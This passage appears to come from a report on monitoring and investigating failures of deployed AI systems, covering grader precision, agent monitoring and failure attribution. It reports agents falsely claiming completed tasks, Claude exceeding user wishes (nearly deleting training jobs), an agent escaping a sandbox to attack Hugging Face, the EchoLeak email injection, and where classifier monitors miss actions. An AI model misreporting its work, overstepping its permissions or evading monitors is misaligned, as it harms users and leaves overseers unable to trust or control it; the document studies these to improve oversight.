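This argument is serious when the AI and the person have the same information. But many diagnostic studies give both of them a correct written case. These studies test whether a doctor can judge the case better than the AI, which doctors increasingly cannot, and not whether a doctor would notice an error in the case itself. In the triage example, a nurse who deferred to the rating would have relied on a blood pressure reading from the spring, while a nurse who looked at the man might have seen that he was pale and sweating. The officials who stopped the boarding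 also went back to the evidence behind the report.

A low rate of harm in a trial can also be misleading, because it may mean that people resist bad advice or only that they rarely receive any. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists became less accurate by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 0.2% of observations. That is reassuring about the tool as a whole, but the rate is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. By the same measure, Chanda's physicians gave up a correct answer after wrong advice in only 2.3% of decisions, although they did so in 35% of the cases where it could have happened.

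The Swedish results are compatible with Passi and Singh's argument, because the screening programme met most of their conditions. The radiologists were experts, saw the same image as the AI and could call a woman back for more tests whatever the AI suggested. The AI also directed their attention to the cases most likely to need it. In the triage hospital, by contrast, nurses re-examined only patients the assistant had rated four or five, so they had no chance to correct a dangerously low rating.

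Directing reviewers' attention well can matter more than a small gain in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A deployer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to expect that difference.

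### Blame without control

After a failure, investigators often find that someone approved the output, and they may be tempted to look no further. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the organisations that designed the system and decided how to use it.

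Passi and Singh's four conditions are a rough test of whether the blame is fair. The temporary nurse in the triage example did not know that the form filled in old readings, could not see that it had, and had no power to change it. The nurse could have measured the man's blood pressure, and perhaps should have, but the form made that optional and the queue was long. Most of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the form and with the managers who left the department short of staff.

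The analyst in the ship case had more control. Nobody has reported that the analyst had to use a chatbot or was prevented from checking its answer against the manifest. But the analyst worked in a system with no common standard for such checks, and other people prepared to act on the report. News accounts differ on whose mistake it was. Schuler writes that the chatbot misidentified the cargo, while the summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the error to the analyst.

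Unfair blame also makes another failure more likely. If the hospital dismisses the temporary nurse and does nothing else, the form will keep filling in old readings, and the next temporary nurse won't know about it either.

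## How monitoring separates failures from normal behaviour

Operators miss many failures, so organisations also use software monitors to look for them. A monitor has to find a few bad runs among many good ones, where a run is one use of the system from request to result. How well it does this depends on what the organisation logs, which records it samples, how it scores them, what score triggers an alarm and who reads the alarm.

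### The parts of a monitoring pipeline

MagicSchool makes AI products for schools, and millions of teachers use them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how the company monitors these products. Its pipeline sends a sample of real exchanges to 21 graders. Each grader is a language model with written instructions for spotting one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. It returns a pass or a fail with a reason, and the fails go to analysts, who decide whether to change the product. A separate system handles urgent problems in real time.

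Each part of the pipeline can miss failures. MagicSchool gives many of its graders only a single response, because too much context can make a language model less accurate. Those graders therefore cannot detect that a response answers the wrong question. Sampling can miss rare failures. If ten runs in a million fail and a monitor examines a random 1% of runs, there is a 90% chance that it examines none of the ten.

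In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions before they happen. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It doesn't receive the results of earlier actions either, since these may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, if Claude tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier cannot determine whether Claude found the job's name in a list or invented it.

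The two companies also differ in who receives an alarm. In auto mode, a blocked action goes back to Claude, which usually finds another way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore leads to one retry in auto mode, but takes up an analyst's time at MagicSchool.

### Ten failures in a million runs

Suppose a system completes a million runs, ten of which are failures, and a monitor catches 99% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good runs. The monitor will catch about ten failures and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. At two minutes per alarm, one person would need about eight weeks of full-time work to read them all.

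The general formula is:

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of failures the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of good runs it wrongly flags. When failures are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on *f*. Raising *s* from 99% to 100% would barely change that share. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.001% would leave ten false alarms, and half of all alarms would be real.

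Most flags can be wrong even when failures are much more common than this. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that check the citations in research papers. If 2% of citations are bad, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct, so a flag only doubles the chance that a citation is bad. A more cautious model caught fewer bad citations, but a larger share of its flags were correct because it wrongly flagged far fewer good ones.

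MagicSchool had the same problem. Over six months, its graders made 2.5 million evaluations and recorded 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined those failures and confirmed only 6% of them. The second model could have been wrong too, but in a closer audit, on a benchmark of 2,482 invented cases, only 24 of the graders' 4,002 flags (0.6%) were real.

### What a stricter monitor misses

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the score needed to trigger an alarm. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured the drawback of doing this when detecting "false success", in which an agent reports that it has finished a task but has not. A simple detector scored simulated customer-service runs, about 7% of which were false successes.

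| Share of runs flagged | False successes caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 31% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 5% | 51% | 72% |

The 10% setting looks like a reasonable compromise only because false success was so common. At that setting the detector wrongly flags about 5% of good runs, so in a million runs with ten failures, it would raise more than 50,000 false alarms to find seven of the failures.

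A second monitor could review only the runs that the first one flagged. Suppose it also catches 99% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good runs. If the two monitors make mistakes independently, the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier example fall to 100, almost all the real failures stay flagged, and precision rises from 0.1% to about 9%.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for finding security flaws, warns that this gain depends on the two monitors making independent mistakes. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's mistakes, about 5,000 false alarms remain and precision is 0.2%. The review concludes that two prompts to the same model act as one detector and add delay.

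Auto mode suggests that this is too pessimistic. Its classifier uses one model twice. The model first acts as a fast filter, which answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to block an action if in doubt. If the filter flags the action, the model looks at the same information again and reasons before it answers. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the full process only 0.4%. The second stage probably helps so much because many of the filter's false alarms come from its instructions to be cautious, not from a misunderstanding that both stages share.

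The careful review also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The fast filter missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate for the full process could be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change to a program has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

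At these rates, the fast filter would catch about nine of the ten failures in a million runs and raise 85,000 false alarms. The full process would catch about eight and raise 4,000. The full process is the better choice if a false alarm takes up someone's time and a failure is easy to undo, but not if a single failure could destroy a company's records.

MagicSchool made its monitor stricter in several ways, including running some graders up to five times on the same response and raising a flag only if every run fails it. If each run wrongly fails 10% of good responses at random, five runs together will fail only 0.001%. But if each run catches 95% of real failures, five together will catch only 77%. Repetition also doesn't correct mistakes in the grader's instructions, because every run uses the same ones.

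The team therefore rewrote many of the graders' instructions. The grader for excessive praise had failed any response with three or more encouraging phrases close together, even if it praised specific strengths in a student's work and then corrected a weakness. Under the new instructions, only clear cases fail. The team also chose the best model for each grader.

After these changes, the graders raised 88 flags on the benchmark, of which 43 were real, so precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. The improvement is probably smaller in practice, because the team had tuned the graders on the same benchmark and audited the old and new flags differently. The graders also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of deliberately severe failures, but that is weak evidence about how many moderate failures they now miss. One grader was tested on only 12 severe cases, and it could catch all 12 even if it missed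 a quarter of such failures overall.

### Wrong outputs that look right

Conventional software monitoring checks for crashes, timeouts and error codes. An AI system can fail without producing any of these, because a wrong answer can be as fluent and correctly formatted as a right one.

In one of Advani's examples, an airline's AI agent told a customer that it had updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained no record of either. Such false successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

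The share was only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may explain why false success was rare there, but telecom was the only domain that had one, and it may have differed in other ways.

An agent that combines two tables incorrectly can pair every row of one with every row of the other, turning 1,000 orders and 1,000 customers into a million rows. The result is still a valid table with sensible column names. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) argues that a language model would not detect this error in its own output, while a simple rule about the number of rows would catch it immediately.

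*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that plausible failures are especially dangerous because they resemble ordinary work, so organisations come to treat them as normal. The paper doesn't estimate how common such failures are, and Advani's estimates cover only simulated tasks.

It is also hard to tell whether a monitor for plausible failures is working. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes one that checked a working agent's output every morning. It raised no alarms in 12 days, so the researchers could not calculate its precision. Users found no relevant failures in that time either. There may have been none, or both the monitor and the users may have missed them. Planting faults, as the researchers had done in earlier tests, at least shows whether such a monitor can still raise an alarm.

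### Telling a change from chance

With conventional software, an engineer can often store the correct output and check that the program still produces it. This rarely works for a language model, because many different answers may be acceptable. Rao and colleagues note that an agent may also produce different results when it performs the same task twice. One odd output is therefore weak evidence that something has changed, so organisations have to track how often odd outputs occur.

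Rates vary by chance too. Suppose an agent normally completes 90% of its tasks, and its deployer checks 100 runs a day. On most days the measured rate will be between 84% and 96%, so a real fall to 87% could go unnoticed for some time. With 1,000 runs a day, the normal range would be about 88% to 92%, and the deployer would probably see the fall within a day or two.

Drift can change both the normal rate and the monitor. At MagicSchool, the share of responses that passed the factual accuracy grader fell from 97% to 11% in a single day because a vendor had upgraded the model behind the grader. The products were fine, but the team spent considerable time establishing that nothing else had changed. Results from before deployment can also be a misleading baseline, because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

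### When one model grades another

Few organisations can pay people to check 1,000 runs a day, so many use language models instead. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as graders across about 541,000 judgments.

One of their benchmarks asks which of two chatbot answers is better. One grader agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.48. Part of that gap probably arises because the 85% excludes comparisons the experts scored as ties. Some graders were also consistent but biased towards answers in one position. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated a comparison, but Gemini favoured one position about 63% of the time and Qwen about 69%, compared with 50% for an unbiased grader. Running such a grader five times would not remove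 the bias.

The best models did much better on questions with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct answer about 96% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B did so only 66% of the time, although it had ranked fifth of the 21 on the chatbot comparisons. A deployer therefore has to test a grader on the task it will perform.

False success seems particularly hard to detect. Advani tried five models as graders with several different prompts, and none reached an AUC above 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. A much simpler detector, trained on the words and phrases in each run, reached 0.83. The graders tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished, whether or not it had. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when Advani removed the agent's final message, but giving it the full task specification did not raise its score further.

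Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the detector catches 72% of false successes and the best grader 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because about half the runs in the graders' test were false successes, so even a perfect grader that flagged 10% of runs could have caught only about a fifth of the false successes. The detector still does clearly better on AUC, which is a fairer comparison. Newer models than the five Advani tested may make better graders, but they would still have to judge from a transcript whether something happened in a database.

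The detector's AUC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. Training it on 50 to 100 examples of each kind from the new domain recovered most of the loss, but someone has to find and label those examples.

Graders are more reliable when they have an official answer to compare with. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader checked GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes and agreed with people on 88.3% of them. It caught 97% of the wrong answers and wrongly failed 15% of the right ones. More than a quarter of the answers were wrong, so about 72% of its fail verdicts were correct. If only one answer in 1,000 had been wrong, only 0.6% of its fail verdicts would have been correct at the same error rates. A grader's agreement with people in a test is therefore a poor guide to what share of its fail verdicts will be correct in use,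 unless failures are equally common in both.

### What practitioners told NIST

Much of the evidence so far comes from individual systems, but a March 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues surveys monitoring more broadly. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted comments from the participants and excerpts from the papers by theme. This produced six categories of monitoring, each with its own difficulties.

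| Category | Question | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Good ground truth is often missing |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs are scattered across components |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Deployers know little about who users are and what they intend |
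| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow relevant laws and rules? | Few organisations check for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Measures of benefit to people are undeveloped |

Other problems affected every category. Participants wanted trusted standards and said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The right measure depends on the use, so a vendor cannot easily build one tool for everyone. Monitoring can intrude on users' privacy, and it is expensive enough that some customers will not pay for it. Vendors release new features faster than deployers can work out how to monitor them, and organisations struggle to hire people with the right skills. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the survey, lists open questions that include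 how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. This is plausible and fits the evidence on how operators miss failures, but the comparison is rough. The survey counted individual workshop comments but whole papers, and neither the participants nor the papers were a random sample.

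One participant expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. If so, surveys would probably miss failures that users like, such as sycophancy.

### Reading more than people can

Despite these problems, automated monitoring can examine far more activity than people can. Reviewing MagicSchool's 2.5 million evaluations at one minute each would take a person about 20 years of full-time work. Advani's detector takes about 1.2 milliseconds per run, so it could score a million runs in 20 minutes on an ordinary processor. A language model that takes four seconds per run would need 46 days to score them one at a time, though a company can run many copies at once.

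Fatigue also doesn't affect software. In the experiment where auto mode's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, the classifier's block rate stayed the same throughout a session, while the testers' rate fell. Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. In one case inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped Claude from shutting down processes and deleting jobs, which would have destroyed training work running on hundreds of processors.

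The figures from real sessions are weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have given Claude safer tasks. A language model rated the harm, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Still, the two sets of results agree, and auto mode is very likely an improvement for someone who approves nearly everything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

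Combining different monitors can help a little. Advani's detector and the best grader caught partly different failures, and using both raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.86. A larger gain may come from checking an agent's reports against an independent record. If an agent tells a customer that it has issued a refund, a short program can look for the payment in the database, and the result does not depend on how confident the message sounds.

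## How the cause of a failure is traced

An alarm or a complaint shows that something may have gone wrong, but seldom why. To find the cause, an investigator has to reconstruct what happened from evidence that is usually split among several organisations.

### Who holds the evidence

In the triage example, suppose the model runs on a cloud company's servers and another company runs the database of patient records. After the bleeding man collapses, each party knows something different.

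| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | How it trained the model and what it changed in each version | The hospital's form and procedures |
| Cloud host | Which server handled the request, and any errors there | Whether the rating was right |
| Hospital (deployer) | Staffing, procedures and what happened to the man | Changes inside the model |
| Records company (tool provider) | Which blood pressure reading it supplied, and the date | What the form did with the reading |
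| Nurse (user) | That nobody measured the man's blood pressure | That the form filled in an old reading |

To explain the rating, someone has to combine what the nurse knows with what the records company knows. Rao and colleagues found several obstacles to sharing this information. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally pass on without consent, and a vendor may have promised its business customers not to share their information. Developers treat details of their models as trade secrets, and may fear lawsuits if they reveal what data they used for training. If an employee used a personal account, the employer may not know which company to ask.

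Failures involving agents are also harder to trace because there is no standard way for agents to identify themselves. When an agent books a flight or changes a file on another company's system, that company may record only an anonymous request. An identifier would help, but even one without a name could expose the user, because a third party might work out who they are from the times and details of the agent's actions.

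Developers have even less evidence about failures in open-weight models, which anyone can download. A hospital that runs a copy on its own computers doesn't send the developer logs, and it may have retrained the model. If the model fails, the developer may never hear of it, in which case it can't warn other hospitals that use the same model.

Logs can be hard to combine even inside one organisation. Rao and colleagues note that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant. If two servers' clocks differ by two seconds, a reply can appear in the combined log before the question that prompted it.

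### Replaying a failure

An investigator who has the evidence can try to make the failure happen again. A replay has four main steps:

1. Save the logs before the system deletes them, and note the exact versions of the model and the software around it.
2. Rebuild the conditions. This means using the same instructions, settings and inputs, and returning every tool to its earlier state, down to the contents of a shopping basket.
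3. Run the system several times and count how often it fails.
4. Change one thing, run it again from that point, and see whether the failure rate changes.

In the triage case, the investigator would submit the man's record again and get another rating of two. If the investigator then replaced the old blood pressure reading with his real one, the rating might rise to five. This would show that the old reading affected the rating, but not how it got into the record. To find that out, the investigator would also have to replay the form.

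A language model may respond differently each time it gets the same input, so replaying a task may not reproduce the failure. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in 2% of attempts at a task. An investigator would need about 150 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If another 150 replays after a repair produced no failures, the investigator could conclude only that the rate is probably below 2%, by the rule of three.

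Replaying a failure is less informative if the vendor has silently updated the model since it occurred. If the new version performs well, the investigator cannot tell whether the update removed the fault or the fault is just rare. The same problem arises if an agent read a web page that has since changed.

Missing logs can make a replay impossible. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also let some approved customers opt out of storage. If someone complains six weeks after the event, the record of the conversation may no longer exist.

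### Three faults at once

Even a company that builds its own model and runs many of the servers can struggle to find the cause of a failure. In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic at first found these reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August and found three separate faults in its infrastructure, which it described that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

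| Fault | What happened | Models | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, from 5 August | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | Fix released from 4 September |
| Corrupted output, from 25 August | A wrong setting made out-of-place text likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Compiler fault, from late August | The software that picks the next word sometimes discarded the most probable one | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

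The routing fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across servers, which unintentionally misrouted many more requests. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code had at least one message misrouted.

Users' experiences differed because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, the user's next requests were likely to go there too. If Anthropic had routed every request at random with a 0.8% error rate, about 55% of users would have reached a wrong server at least once in 100 requests. If routing had been completely sticky, 0.8% of users would have reached a wrong server every time and everyone else would never have reached one. The real pattern was somewhere in between, so some people complained of constant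 problems while others saw nothing wrong.

Anthropic's tests did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that makes a syntax error, reads the error message and corrects it will still pass a test, although a user would have lost time. The tests were also noisy. Suppose that sending requests to the wrong servers cut their success rate on some task from 90% to 70%. If 0.8% of requests were affected, the average would fall by only 0.16 percentage points, and Anthropic would need roughly 140,000 runs to distinguish that from chance, compared with about 350 runs if 16% were affected. If the tests bypassed the routing, no number of runs would reveal a routing fault. Anthropic has since decided to test continuously on the systems that serve real users.

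Privacy controls also slowed the engineers by limiting their access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. As a result, the engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a fault. These controls are valuable, and Anthropic said it would build better tools for investigating reports without reducing users' privacy.

The three faults also made each other harder to identify. At the end of August, any of them could have caused a bad answer from Sonnet 4. Anthropic says users helped to separate them by reporting specific changes and examples of odd behaviour. A report of Thai characters, for instance, is far more useful than a report that Claude seems less intelligent. The faults also varied by platform, since only the routing fault affected customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google.

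The compiler fault was the hardest to trace. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision, with some calculations using 16 bits and others 32. In August they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words quickly. For some combinations of settings, the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

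Replay was unreliable because this fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually wrote a small program that reproduced it. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there as a precaution. Anthropic also replaced the shortcut with an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

### Too much evidence

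A later attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, created the opposite problem by leaving investigators with a large number of actions to review. An agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and attacked the company over four and a half days. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that investigators reconstructed 17,600 of the agent's actions. Reading them at two minutes each would take one person about 15 weeks of full-time work.

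The agent had also passed through other organisations' systems before it reached Hugging Face, and the few steps that worked there were hidden among thousands that failed. Hugging Face judged it impractical to reconstruct the attack by hand, so it used AI to help build the timeline, decode the attacker's files and list the exposed passwords and keys. Investigators of large agent failures will probably have to do the same, so it matters how well AI systems can find the cause of a failure in a log.

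### Finding the decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) was the first major test of tracing failures to their causes. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems of language-model agents that tried to answer practical questions. Three experts read the logs and marked the decisive error in each. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps change accordingly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualified, the experts chose the earliest.

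The experts who labeled the failures in Who&When spent about 84 hours on the task, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that these labels come from the experts' opinions of what a correction would have done, not from running the corrected version.

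Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors. Given the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but it found the exact step less often than random guessing would. It was better at finding the step when it read the log one step at a time, but still succeeded in only 14.2% of cases. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero for all the methods.

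The same methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In one hand-built system of five agents, every method found that the web-browsing agent was most often at fault, as the experts had. That result could help a developer decide which agent to improve, but it could not show an investigator what caused a particular failure.

Newer methods are much more accurate. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps used information from which earlier steps. The model then looks for suspicious steps and traces their effects through the map. In one failure, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in the table at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the cause. Using GLM-5.2 as the model, it found the right agent in 72.3% of Who&When cases and the exact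 step in 52.7%.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *RecordRoute*, finding the exact step in 90.9% of the text cases in Who&When Pro, a larger dataset of artificial failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's builders inserted an error into a successful run and kept the cases in which the run then failed. This gives unusually firm evidence that the error caused the failure, but an inserted error can also leave traces that a natural one would not.

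In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that the logs from one agent system in a dataset of inserted errors contained the agent's reasoning only up to the error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore identified the error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these logs scored at least as well, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models without that training lost at most nine points.

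RecordRoute's accuracy was lower on a set of natural failures, at 27.1%, than on failures made by inserting errors. Clues left by the inserted errors may explain part of the difference, but the natural runs were also longer, with about 27 steps each instead of six, and there were far fewer of them to learn from.

Failures still seem hard to trace when runs are long. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 natural failures with an average of 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps followed the original error. The best of six methods found the exact step where the error occurred in 24.1% of cases and came within five steps in 37.4%. All six used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in that comparison, so a stronger model might do better. Even two human annotators labelling the same failure chose the same step only 40.3% of the time.

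### What the logs should hold

Failures are hard to trace partly because logs can be incomplete. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that at least 21% of its cases cannot be attributed reliably because of this. They built a set of 220 failures with complete records and a working copy of each system. Their main method found the exact step that caused the failure in 17% of cases from outputs alone and in 30% from complete records. Letting it rerun parts of the system raised this to 33%, so complete records helped considerably more than reruns in this test.

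Ezell and colleagues set out what developers and deployers should record so that someone can analyse an agent's failures. Their list has three parts.

| Record | What it should hold | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, user requests, outside information, the model's written reasoning, its actions, and the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software, all with times and identifiers | Did the agent see the warning before it acted? |
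| System records | Exact version and settings, how the developer trained the model, and a log of changes to the model and software | Did the fault begin with an update? |
| Tool records | Each tool's version and permissions, the agent's requests, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use | Did the agent choose the wrong file, or did the tool return it? |

Ezell and colleagues link records of an agent's failure to three kinds of cause. System factors, such as training data or a faulty filter, are present wherever people use the agent. Contextual factors, such as a vague request or a web page with malicious instructions, are specific to one occasion. "Cognitive errors" are mistakes in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, chooses an action or carries it out. The researchers use the term to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

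EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data, without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Outsiders can tell from public information that Copilot's filters missed the malicious text, but not whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These explanations might call for different fixes. To decide between them, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning, and even that reasoning might not reflect how the model reached its decision.

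Recording everything would also create risks, because the logs would contain private messages and perhaps passwords. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest that an incident report include only redacted logs and basic facts about the system and its tools. The company would keep the complete records for a limited period and give investigators access on request. It would keep them longer if an investigation began, or where failures are more likely or more serious, for example if an agent can spend a user's money. These proposals are sensible, but they mostly depend on companies adopting them voluntarily, and nobody has shown how many more causes investigators would find with them.

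### Is there a root cause?

Most of these studies assume that each failure has one correct explanation. Kim and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They asked three experts to go through 289 logs and mark every step that had contributed to a failure. Of the marked steps, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thought it was fine to start by writing code.

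Language models are better at tracing the cause of a failure than earlier tests suggested, according to In and colleagues. When they ran models several times and ranked the steps by how often the models chose them, the rankings matched the experts' far better than chance. This is a more forgiving test, however, because a model gets credit for finding any step that an expert marked. It shows that models can produce a useful list of possible causes, which is easier than identifying the actual cause.

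There is some evidence that people can agree on which error caused a failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled the critical error in each of 486 failures, and at least two of them agreed in 98.2% of customer-service cases and 91.9% of programming cases. But at least two of three people could agree in 98% of cases even if any given pair agreed only about a third of the time.

Some disagreements about what caused a failure come from different definitions of "cause". Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it at step 5. Who&When defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which here is step 3. Chen and colleagues would choose step 5, because the system could still have recovered until then. More data would not settle which answer is right. Which step a developer should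 examine depends on whether they want to reduce invented facts (step 3) or improve the checker (step 5).

Sometimes nothing an agent did caused the failure, so an investigator who must always name an agent's mistake will sometimes be wrong. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs and excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

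Searching for a root cause works best when something is broken. Each of Anthropic's three faults had a technical cause that engineers could remove. Even so, the precision mismatch was real and a plausible explanation for the compiler fault, but it was not the full explanation. An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. When Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a method that writes reusable instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the original method.

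The idea of a root cause is less helpful when several normal conditions combine to cause harm. In the triage case, old blood pressure readings endanger two patients a month. Halving the number of old readings would reduce that to one, and re-examining half of all patients with low ratings would have about the same effect. The harm requires both the old readings and the lack of a second examination, and there is no basis in these figures for calling either one the root cause.

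The hospital can still choose between repairs by comparing their costs and how many future failures each would prevent. If 40 nurses skip the measurement equally often, retraining the one who saw the bleeding man would prevent about one dangerous case every 20 months. Making the form reject old readings would prevent two a month, whichever nurse was on duty.

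## How warnings are lost inside an organisation

The hospital can fix its triage form only if someone who can order the fix learns about the old readings. Suppose three people each notice part of the problem before the bleeding man arrives. A nurse sees a blood pressure on the screen that nobody has measured, and mentions it to a colleague. A doctor finds a patient much sicker than the rating suggested, and assumes the illness developed quickly. A clerk tells the IT help desk that the form is filling in blank fields, and the help desk closes the request because the form is working as designed.

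The form has no fault for the help desk to deal with, and so far there are no injuries for the hospital's safety team to investigate. Warnings often get lost this way. One team sees a signal, but it fits no category that would send it to another team. Someone judges it harmless, and nobody with the power to act hears of it.

### Why people carry on

Each of these judgments can be reasonable given what the person making it knows. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system has a serious problem, and three teams each see a different sign that is five times as likely if the problem exists as if it doesn't. One sign raises the odds from 1:99 to 5:99, a chance of about 5%. If the signs are independent, all three raise the odds to 125:99, a chance of about 56%. Someone who knew about all three signs would probably stop the system, but each team, having seen only one, would probably carry on working.

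People can also get used to a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had found damaged seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. As Singh summarises the study, technical problems became acceptable because people repeatedly judged the risks manageable. Each decision to proceed could then become a reason to accept further problems.

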